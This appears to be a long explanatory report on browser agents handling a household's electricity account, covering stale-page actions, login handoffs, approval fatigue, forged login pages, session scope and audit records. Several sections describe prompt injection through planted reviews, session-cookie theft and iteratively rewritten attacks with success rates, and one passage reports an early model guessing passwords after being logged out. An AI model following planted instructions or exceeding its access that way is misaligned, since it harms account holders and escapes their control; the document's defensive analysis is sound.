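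An agent looks at a page, takes several seconds to decide what to do and then acts on a page that may have changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine custom-built pages and five real websites. On some pages, a pop-up appeared where the agent was about to click. On others, the facts changed after the agent had looked. For example, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700. Two of the test pages had a one-time code or a CAPTCHA that expired before the agent submitted it.

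All ten agents failed every test in which facts changed or a check expired. Three resisted the pop-ups because they select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. This method doesn't protect them when the price changes, because the right button is still there.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. The monitor records changes to the page's content and layout while the model decides what to do. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the monitor, the agent acted on an outdated page in every case, even with a written warning to be careful about page updates, but with the monitor it never did. The page can still change unnoticed between the final check and the click,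 but that gap is about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds of planning.

The perfect score is based on outdated actions, not completed tasks, so an agent that cancelled every click would also get it. Many websites constantly refresh advertisements and other harmless content, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge can trigger unnecessary alerts. Each alert would call the account holder back to a task she had just handed over.

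In a handoff, the gap can also begin much earlier, when the person looks at the price. Suppose the account holder approves a switch at 24 cents, but the price rises to 26 cents before the agent opens the contract page. The monitor wouldn't detect the change, because it starts recording only when the agent looks at that page. The agent therefore has to compare the final price with the one she approved, and ask her again if they differ. Biometric Update describes the same precaution for access to company data, where the system checks after an approval that the employee is still eligible.

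Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers should eventually make this check. The agent would submit a click together with a condition, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. Until browsers support this, an agent that works through a website can make the delay between its check and its click very short but can't eliminate it.

### When the code expires before the person answers

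Suppose the agent already has the password for an account with a supplier. It enters the password at 14:00, and the supplier texts the account holder a code that lasts ten minutes. She is in a meeting and doesn't pick up her phone until 14:12, so the supplier rejects the code. If the agent requested a new code at 14:10, she may still be in time. But if it keeps requesting codes while she is away, it could fill her phone with messages, and the supplier might lock the account.

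A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that her response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of eight minutes, which means that she usually answers fairly soon but sometimes takes much longer. The probability that she answers within ten minutes is:

1 − e^(−10/8) ≈ 0.71

A task with three such handoffs succeeds only if she answers in time on each occasion. If the occasions are independent, the probability is 0.71³, or about 36%. The same formula gives the chances for other time limits:

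| Time limit | Example | One handoff | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Default wait in *handraise*; default lifetime of Cloudflare's link | 46% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | The texted code in this example | 71% | 36% |
| 30 minutes | Longest time limit for a handoff at Cloudflare | 98% | 93% |
| 60 minutes | Longest lifetime of Cloudflare's link | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Both the ten minutes and the average of eight are assumptions, and real response times are less regular than the formula assumes. Someone in a meeting may answer within seconds or not for an hour. Handoffs close together also aren't independent, because a person who has just answered probably still has her phone in her hand, so the 36% figure is more realistic for three handoffs spread over a day.

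The agent can avoid the problem by contacting the account holder before it triggers the code. It stops at the login page at 14:00 without entering the password and sends her a message. She is in a meeting and confirms at 14:12 that she is ready. The agent then submits the password, and the code arrives while she is looking at her phone, so the 12-minute wait doesn't count towards the code's ten-minute limit. If she needs one minute on average to enter the code, again with an exponential distribution, the chance of missing the limit is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

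OpenAI's secure sign-in form produces this order automatically, because the user enters the password herself and the website then sends the code. The risk arises when software enters the password while she is away, or when the agent clicks a button that triggers a step-up check. In the second case, it helps that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a financial or legal commitment, because the user will have just replied when the supplier's text arrives.

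Calling first doesn't pause the other time limits. A Solari browser that started at 14:00 would be gone by 14:12, and so would a live-view link with a five-minute limit. A developer can keep the link from expiring too early by creating it only when the person responds to the message. The browser can also start later, provided that the agent's software has saved the plan and can return to the login page.

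In the developers' own test of *handraise*, an agent attempted 40 tasks behind a login that required a code from an authenticator app. It completed none of the 20 runs without help, because it had no way to get the code. It completed 19 of the 20 runs in which it could request a takeover, and in the remaining run the browser session reached its ten-minute limit during the handoff. The agent could resume in the same session, but a script played the part of the person and took a median of 5.5 seconds, so the test did not measure how often a real person would have answered in time.

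## What a person can check before signing in or approving

The account holder may respond in time and still have little idea what she is agreeing to. She gave the agent its task in the morning, has thought about other things since, and now sees a login form on her phone. Signing in is meant to let the agent into her account with the electricity supplier, but if the form is fake, it lets in whoever forged it.

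### What the request tells her

To judge a sign-in request, a person needs to know which website the login is for, which account the agent will enter, why the agent needs the login now, what it has done so far and what it will do next. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the sign-in request shows the website, but the person has to look elsewhere for most of the rest.

| What she needs to know | Where she can find it |
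|---|---|
| Which website is asking | The address and the preview of the form, or the live page |
| Which account the agent will enter | The username she types |
| Why it needs the login now | The conversation with ChatGPT |
| What it has done so far | The progress reports in the conversation |
| What it will do next | Her original instructions, and a later request for confirmation if the action is hard to reverse |

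A person can use the username to check which account the agent will use only when there is a login form to fill in. If an earlier session is still open, no form appears, and the agent may start work in the wrong account, such as one she manages for her mother.

Many approval prompts contain much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such prompts, found some that asked only "Allow this action?", which leaves the person more or less guessing. In commercial products, most prompts show a raw command on a single line. A short command can be as hard to understand as a long one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The equivalent on a website would be a request to click "Continue".

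Even an exact description of the action may not be enough, because it can leave out the facts that make the action harmful, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose the agent asks to upload a file called "usage.csv" to a price comparison website. The prompt shows the account holder the file's name and the website's address, but not that the agent built the file from her bills an hour earlier and included her home address and bank details. She would have to remember that earlier step or look it up.

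### Coming back to a task the agent did alone

Psychologists studied this problem long before there were AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person supervising it loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely. They then end up "out of the loop", meaning they understand the system's current state less well and intervene less effectively.

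In the familiar case of automated driving, a driver who has to take back the wheel may have only seconds before the next bend. An account holder at a login page has minutes to read and doesn't risk a crash. She has less information than the driver, though, because he sees the road as soon as he looks up, while the login page shows her almost nothing of how the agent got there.

The closest evidence comes from a study of people supervising a browser agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI. This Microsoft research tool lists each step the agent takes, keeps screenshots and lets the person take over the browser. One task, much like comparing electricity plans, was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes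 if they visited four times a year.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

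The record contained all the information, but participants found it long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". An account holder who opens her phone between meetings will probably read even less of it than participants who had come to a laboratory to read it.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured the same thing with more people and better controls, but in programming rather than on websites. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks each, which an agent carried out for them. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden mistake. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

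Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it. Time on the task separated these two groups better than confidence did. Part of the difference is the time needed for the repair, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes would have helped everyone, but they do suggest that the time a login allows helps only people who use it.

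The study also included mistakes that made the checks fail, and participants readily identified these. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after one of these visible failures, participants caught the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without any mistake came in between, they caught one in 11. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the gap is real, a scare with a forged page offers little protection after several logins have gone smoothly.

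In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 people who use agents rated different kinds of failure, and they rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what anyone caught.

### Approval fatigue

A person who gets too many requests may stop reading them. In its August 2026 post, NIST compares overly chatty agents with MFA bombing, the flood of login requests described earlier. Uber was breached through MFA bombing in September 2022. The attacker already had a contractor's password, and the contractor refused several requests before approving one.

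NIST argues that companies ask for human approval partly so that someone is accountable for what the agent does. When people tap "Allow" just to keep the work moving, approval no longer serves that purpose, because nobody made a decision.

Requests from a person's own agent are harder to judge than login requests that arrive when she isn't logging in to anything. She can protect herself from the unexpected ones by refusing them all, but she should approve most of her agent's requests. If 19 out of 20 are harmless, approving all of them without reading gives the right result 95% of the time, and she gets little practice at recognising the harmful one.

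The number of requests will probably grow. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of them as agents multiply. An executive of iProov, which sells face verification, said at an industry conference that some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026).

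There is good evidence that people get tired of prompts. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The paper warns that when software learns from past approvals, a long run of them may reflect tiredness rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. We can't tell from these figures how often automatic approval goes well, because every report concerned damage.

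*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured approval rates. In the study, 113 people in the United States, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

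One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The table shows how often participants approved the seven unrequested actions when prompted.

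| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | AI model filtered first | Own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old timesheet permanently | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
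| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group, with 18 prompts, approved the least, although approval fatigue would lead one to expect it to approve the most. The rates in the last column are inflated because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and those who remained were presumably more permissive. But even counting the actions its rules blocked automatically, the third group did worst, stopping 40% of all unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second.

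This doesn't refute approval fatigue, because a habit of careless approval may take weeks to form, and the first group spent about 142 seconds in total on its decisions, or eight seconds per prompt. The money and messages were also imaginary, so mistakes had no real consequences for the participants. Some of them may have thought that calling the airport was a good idea. Yan's results do show that people who haven't had time to get tired, and who have a plain description of each action in front of them, still approve many actions they never asked for.

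### A forged login page

When the agent searches for the supplier's website, it might follow an advertisement to a copy at a similar address. The copy has a login form, so the agent asks the account holder to sign in, as it should. She has more reason to trust this request than a fraudster's email with the same link, because it comes from software she trusts, concerns a task she assigned, and arrives when she expects to sign in.

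*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is effective. People treat an unexpected email as something to inspect, but they treat an agent as someone they have given a job to, so they think about whether the job is done instead of whether the page is safe.

The account holder also can't treat an empty login form as a warning sign. In her own browser, her password manager normally fills in the supplier's login, so an empty form would make her question the page. OpenAI's cloud browser has none of her saved passwords or extensions, so the form is empty on the genuine page too. If she uses her password manager to complete OpenAI's sign-in form, it presumably compares its saved logins with the address of that form, which belongs to ChatGPT, and not with the address of the website behind it. The manager might then offer nothing, and she would look up the supplier's password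 and paste it in.

She can still read the address that OpenAI displays, and OpenAI's phishing review may stop the request before she sees it. If neither exposes the forgery, she enters her password on the forged page, and the forger can immediately use it on the real website. The supplier then texts a code to her phone, just as she expects, and she enters that on the forged page too.

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice that an agent is deceiving them. They recruited 303 people, most of them university graduates who use AI daily or frequently. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV manipulated the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to push a preferred company. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had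 seemed unusual.

With only a general notice at the start, 8.6% of participants answered "yes" or "unsure". That share rose to 20% with a warning beside each of the agent's responses, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% could correctly describe what had happened. Technical knowledge didn't help. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals reported a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others.

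None of the nine tasks involved a forged login page, so these rates don't directly apply to one. Anyone who looks for a false address can see it, while participants could hardly see a hidden note in a CV. The comparison between warnings is also less reliable because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results table lists 183, 60 and 60. Even so, three-quarters of the people who got a mid-task alert, the strongest warning in the study, still reported nothing unusual.

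Having a person supervise an agent can still help. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents and people on pages designed to manipulate visitors. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and when they did recognise it, they tended to finish the task anyway. Human oversight improved the results, but it took effort and narrowed people's attention.

### Fewer requests

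Asking people less often, and only about things that matter, can reduce fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends setting limits within which the agent can act alone, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement. It also suggests letting the agent finish a group of related actions and then present them together. The household's agent could submit the new plan, the exit fee and the start date as one request instead of three.

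Yan's study casts doubt on whether fewer requests make people more careful. In the second group, the AI model referred ten actions to participants instead of 18, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that had to decide about everything. Some may have assumed that the software had already filtered out anything dangerous, though the data can't confirm this.

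Users often have little choice about how an agent's actions are approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and the research literature, and found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

Asking only once, when the work is finished, would reduce the number of requests even further. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), this was the most common arrangement at the time. It suits a restaurant recommendation, which the user can ignore, but not a change of electricity contract, which the agent has already made by the time it asks.

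### Plans approved in advance

An agent can also show the account holder its whole plan before it starts. NIST calls this a "flight plan" and mentions it as a way to reduce fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts. Some products already do this, including the coding agent Devin, and Magentic-UI lets people edit the plan first. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguished planning together with an agent from watching it work.

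For the household, the agent's plan might be to collect public prices, sign in to the supplier, read its current supply plan and yearly consumption, compare, and ask before switching. The account holder would then know why a login request arrives and what happens after it, which the sign-in form doesn't show.

The plan would not show her that the agent later typed 3,400 kilowatt-hours into the price calculator instead of 4,300. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. A sensible plan may even make such errors harder to see. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people finished tasks with different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions. People who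 accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Another objection, from South, is that an agent has to adapt to what it finds, so anyone who authorizes it in advance has to grant more access than it will need. This conflicts with the principle of giving software the least access possible. Yan's participants seem to have felt this difficulty, since they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off most of the decisions the rules were supposed to settle.

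A plan is most useful where software can enforce it. If the plan contains the supplier's exact web address, a program can compare it with the address of any page that requests a login, and will detect a changed letter that a busy person would miss.

### Clearer prompts

A prompt could also put the answers to all the account holder's questions in one place. For the login, it might read: "Sign in at supplier.example to read your current plan and yearly consumption. I have compared 14 public plans. I will not change your contract without asking you." She could read it in a few seconds without searching the conversation.

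Participants in Yan's study approved at least 40% of the unrequested actions, even though the prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, the recipient or the amount of money. The prompts deliberately made no recommendation. Adding that the action was not part of the original request might help, but Yan didn't test this.

More detail can also create false confidence. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 new participants an interface that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the relevant screenshot. Participants found errors in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, rating their confidence at 4.8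 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect this was partly due to a column of green ticks, which the interface showed whenever the agent reported success in its own record.

The same could happen with the login prompt above. If the agent writes the text and has been deceived, it will write "supplier.example" while the browser is on a different site. The browser itself therefore has to supply the address, and the account holder must be able to tell which parts of the prompt the model wrote.

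### Checks that don't depend on attention

Passkeys and credential brokers check a website's address even when no one is paying attention. Given the results above, this check looks like the strongest protection against fake login pages, although a passkey on a phone usually fails in a cloud browser.

Passkeys also don't protect against a bad request on a genuine website, including a request that somebody else started. The iProov executive argued that a valid passkey doesn't show whether a person or an agent authorized an action, or what the person intended. His company's solution is to require a live image of the person's face. That would make it much harder for an agent to approve something by itself, but a tired account holder could still look into the camera without thinking about the request.

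She can get part of this protection today from a setting in ChatGPT. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission to visit each new website, but users can also allow individual websites in advance. If she copies the supplier's address from an old bill and allows it before the errand begins, the agent can visit the real website without asking her. If it then asks to visit what appears to be the same supplier's website, that would be a sign that the site may be fake, and she would see it before any page had asked for her password.

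## What the agent can do once it is signed in

When the account holder signs in, the electricity supplier checks her identity once. Its website then accepts every click from the agent's browser until the session ends. She wants the agent to read her current plan and yearly consumption, but the session probably also lets it download old bills, change her bank details, report a move or switch the contract. The supplier hasn't seen her instructions to the agent, so it can't tell which of these actions she wanted.

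A person who logs in on her own laptop also gets a whole session after passing one check. She makes every click in that session herself, so the check still indicates who is acting. When an agent uses the session, its clicks depend on how well the model has understood the task and on what it has read since the login.

Hiding the password from the model doesn't limit what the agent can do after sign-in, because the agent no longer needs the password once its browser holds the supplier's cookie. A website session normally lets the agent do everything the account allows, whereas a delegated token could be limited to reading consumption data.

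### How long the access lasts

OpenAI says that a login in ChatGPT's cloud browser carries over to future tasks until it expires. The website sets the expiry. A bank might end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop might keep one open for months. If the session lasts that long, a login for an errand in January will still work in March, when the account holder asks ChatGPT to do an unrelated task such as finding a restaurant.

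Claude's built-in browser also keeps its logins, and Anthropic advises users to choose carefully which websites they sign in to there, especially ones that handle money. The company's Chrome extension works in the user's own browser and has access to a site for as long as the user stays signed in.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that inherit the user's open sessions from agents that start with a clean browser. This distinction has since become less useful, because a browser that starts clean but saves every login gradually gains the same access.

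A session can continue after the credential's time limit expires. 1Password's extension for Claude keeps an approved login for nine hours at most, but the supplier's cookie can keep the agent signed in for longer.

### The case for staying signed in

Suppose the account holder wants the agent to check every month for a cheaper plan. If the session lasts a year, she signs in once instead of 12 times. If she had to sign in every month, and took eight minutes on average to respond to a code that lasts ten, as assumed earlier, she would miss the code at three or four of those 12 sign-ins, and the agent would have to call her again.

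Fewer logins can also be safer. Each login is a chance for someone to type the password into a forged page, and people can more easily question a login request when the agent should already be signed in. Frequent logins encourage shortcuts such as pasting the password into the chat. A pasted password is worse than an open session because it can start new sessions as long as it stays valid and may open other accounts. Without figures on how often people paste passwords, it is hard to say how much longer sessions would reduce the practice.

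The case is good for a parcel-tracking account but poor for an email account, which receives password resets for other accounts. The electricity account is in between. An unwanted contract could cost the household a few hundred euros, but the agent needs the account only once a month.

### Signing the agent out

In ChatGPT, the account holder can open the cloud browser's settings, choose "Cookies" under "Browser data" and clear the data for the supplier's website or for all websites. The next task that needs the account will then require a new login.

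Notebookcheck writes that the user can't sign the agent out from the website itself. OpenAI doesn't make that claim, and it is doubtful as a general rule because many websites let customers see their open sessions and end them individually.

Where the supplier offers this, it is also the more thorough method. Clearing the cookie deletes the copy in the agent's browser but may leave the session valid on the supplier's servers, so a stolen copy could still work. Changing the password ends old sessions on only some websites.

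Imported cookies need extra care because they give Claude's browser a copy of the session in the account holder's own browser. If she deletes the cookie from one browser, the other stays signed in. Both lose access if she clicks "Log out" and the supplier cancels the session on its servers.

Signing the agent out doesn't reverse anything it did. If it switched the contract, she has to cancel the new one, perhaps within a cooling-off period. The address and consumption figures it read may remain in the conversation, and OpenAI handles them according to her data settings. She should also check whether anyone used the session to add another way into the account, such as a new email address for password resets or a second authorised user.

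### How a web page can misuse an open session

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a program on a price comparison page can't read the supplier's account page in the next tab or click its buttons. But an agent can read and act on both pages, so an attacker can use prompt injection, putting text on the first page to influence what the agent does on the second.

A dishonest salesman who earns a commission on an expensive electricity plan could plant instructions in a customer review on the comparison page. If the agent reads the review while collecting prices and mistakes the instructions for part of its task, it could open the supplier's website and switch the household to his plan. The salesman would not need to learn the password or enter the account himself, and the supplier would see an ordinary request from a valid session.

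Shapira and colleagues attacked four agents from 2025, including Operator and Browser Use, using text that anyone could have posted on a public website. The text led agents to publish messages in the user's name, reveal passwords, send out local files or switch on a camera. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

An attacker can also try to steal the session. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a test in which a malicious page tries to make agents upload the tokens that keep a user signed in. Anyone who obtains such a token may be able to continue the session on another computer, where the safeguards in the agent's software don't apply. Malla and Siby also point out that when a system divides a task among several agents, an agent that knows only its own part may be unable to judge whether a login belongs on the website it is visiting.

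### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to 98%, largely because the tests differ. In July, Anthropic reported results for its browser agent in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated environments, each arranged so that the agent was certain to see the attack. A program checked whether the agent had carried it out. Every model faced ten attempts per environment, with and without "auto mode", which scans incoming pages for planted instructions and uses a separate filter to block dangerous actions. The table gives the results for models that reasoned at length before acting.

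| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode almost eliminated successful attacks, even for models that were easy to deceive without it. But Anthropic tested its own products, and it compared auto mode, the strongest protection it offers, with no safeguards at all. Nobody uses its desktop agent without any safeguards, because the agent always scans incoming pages.

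*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with attacks that a working browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The study placed these attacks in a sandbox with invented private data and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. If the original attack failed, other models studied the agent's response and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total. Some attacks aimed only to falsify the agent's answer to the user, while others had to change something, such as a file or a message.

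| Model | Original attack | Rewritten, to falsify an answer | Rewritten, to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

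The attacks already on the web rarely worked, but repeatedly rewriting them worked against most of the models. The gap between the last two columns also matters for the household, because the salesman would find it easier to get the agent to recommend his plan than to switch the contract.

Chen and colleagues also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed planted instructions, the same model identified them as an attack when asked to inspect the page separately. This supports Anthropic's use of a separate scan, but scans raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this job, flagged about 14% of harmless pages, which would mean five or six false alarms on an errand of 40 pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for this job flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the format of the page. Some of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser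 agent, and the team tested the detector on its own collection of attacks.

At the other extreme, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successful attacks in 140 runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The tasks took several steps on imitation websites, including a shop, a bank and an email service. Saban wrote the attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers. An automated attacker with five tries per case also failed.

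Yet 50.7% of attack attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in an earlier round of Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Saban argues that such gaps arise because the exact wording of an attack matters more than its general type, and because hand-written versions resemble what developers have already trained their models to reject. Saban doesn't rule out that a stronger automated attacker would succeed.

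Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reported that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get so many tries, because they don't know the target's exact set-up and repeated attempts may expose them. But if the product is on general sale, an attacker could buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

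A long session gives attacks more chances as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of planted instructions from the company's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. If each attack has an independent 0.21% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9979^100 ≈ 0.19

An agent that stays signed in for a year while it reads reviews, emails and forums will encounter more attacks than one signed in for ten minutes to run a single errand, which may never encounter any. OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist (Fortune, 2025).

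### Which limits would stop an unwanted contract change

The table applies six limits to two dangers. In the first, the agent tries to switch the contract without permission. In the second, a thief has copied the supplier's cookie and tries to do the same from another computer.

| Limit | Who applies it | Stops the agent? | Stops the thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in the chat | The agent's provider | Yes, if the software asks and the account holder refuses | No |
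| Permission for each website | The agent's provider | No, because she has allowed the supplier's website | No |
| Fresh identity check | The supplier | Yes, unless the agent can get the proof or she provides it | Yes, unless he can get the proof or she provides it |
| Read-only account | The supplier | Yes | Yes, but he can still read the data |
| Short session | Usually the supplier | Only after the session ends | Only after the session ends |
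| Device-bound session | The supplier and the browser | No | Yes, once the copied cookie expires |

ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before it agrees to a new electricity contract. To do so, it has to recognise that the final click commits the account holder, even if the button is labelled only "Continue". OpenAI reports that Astra is much less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions. The agent can read an old bill without asking, since that creates no commitment, and an account holder who gets too many requests may stop reading them.

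By default, ChatGPT asks her permission before opening an unfamiliar website, which helps if planted text directs the agent to send her bills to one. Permission for each website doesn't prevent misuse of a site she has already allowed, and the agent can send her data anywhere from an allowed email account.

A fresh identity check is the best protection the supplier can add to an ordinary account. If the supplier texts the account holder a new code for every change of contract, an agent in a cloud browser can't finish the switch alone. The text should describe the change, because a bare six-digit code looks the same as the login code, and the account holder might enter it out of habit. Some websites also skip further checks for a short time after a successful one, which would let the agent make other changes without a new code. The check doesn't protect the account if the code goes to an email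 account the agent can read.

If the agent signs in with a read-only account, the supplier's servers block it from making the switch, whatever the agent has read or misunderstood. The agent can still complete the comparison, and the account holder makes the switch herself. Business software often lets an administrator create read-only accounts, but an electricity supplier may offer only one login per household.

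Short sessions limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm, but a switch takes only a minute. Short sessions can also interrupt a task, and the agent may respond badly. Anthropic's system card reports that an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

Device-bound sessions are designed to stop cookie theft. At login, the browser creates a key pair and stores the private key in the computer's security hardware. The website issues cookies that last only minutes, and the browser must sign a challenge with the private key to get each new one. A thief who copies a cookie can't renew it on another machine. The agent's clicks come from the right machine, so the website accepts them. For a cloud browser, that machine belongs to the agent's provider. Device binding would probably also break cookie imports, because the cookie would reach Claude's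 browser without the key.

None of the six limits stops the salesman if he only falsifies the comparison. The account holder would then see his plan recommended as the cheapest, confirm the switch in the chat and enter the supplier's code. To catch this, she has to check the price and terms on the supplier's own page before she agrees.

For a single comparison, she could also keep the agent out of the account. It needs only her current plan and yearly consumption, and she can log in on her own laptop, find both and type them into the chat. That takes a few minutes, and the agent never gets a session it could misuse.

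## Showing who acted and who is responsible

Suppose the account holder lets the agent into her account, and six weeks later a bill shows the household on a two-year plan, with a €40 fee for leaving the old one early. She remembers signing in but is sure she never chose a new plan. The supplier replies that somebody entered her password and code and switched the contract two minutes later. Both may be telling the truth as they know it, since the agent could have switched the contract after she signed in.

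### Three records of the same six minutes

In this version of the errand, the account holder gave her approval, and her password manager filled in the password. She then took over the agent's browser to enter the texted code. The table is an invented example of what each company might have recorded, based on how such products work.

| Time | Electricity supplier | Agent provider | Password manager |
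|---|---|---|---|
| 14:12 | Correct password, from an address in a data centre | Agent reached a login page and requested a login | User approved; login filled in at the supplier's address |
| 14:13 | Code sent to the customer's phone | Person took over; screenshots stopped | Nothing |
| 14:14 | Correct code; session opened | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14:16 | Customer switched to the two-year plan | Nothing | Nothing |
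| 14:18 | Customer viewed the account page | Person returned control; new screenshot | Nothing |

Only the supplier recorded the switch, but its log lists every line under "the customer" because the website identifies anyone with a valid session as her. The provider's record is blank at 14:16 because its software had suspended screenshots to protect the code. The password manager had finished its part four minutes earlier.

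Together, the records suggest but don't prove that the account holder made the switch herself, since she had control of the browser at the time. If a fault let the agent keep clicking during the takeover, the provider's record would have the same gap. A thief could also have copied the session cookie, although the supplier can largely rule this out if the switch came from the same data-centre address as the login. The code shows that somebody had her phone, but that person could have been her partner.

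If the switch had happened at 14:25, after she returned control, the provider would probably have a screenshot of the contract page and a record of the agent's click, but the supplier's log would still show "customer".

Even a complete record of the agent's clicks does not settle the whole dispute. The account holder asked for a cheaper plan, and she may or may not have meant one with a two-year commitment. The supplier never saw that request. It knows which terms its website displayed, but not whether the agent told her about the commitment. If a planted review influenced the agent, the evidence is on the website of a third company, which may have since deleted the review.

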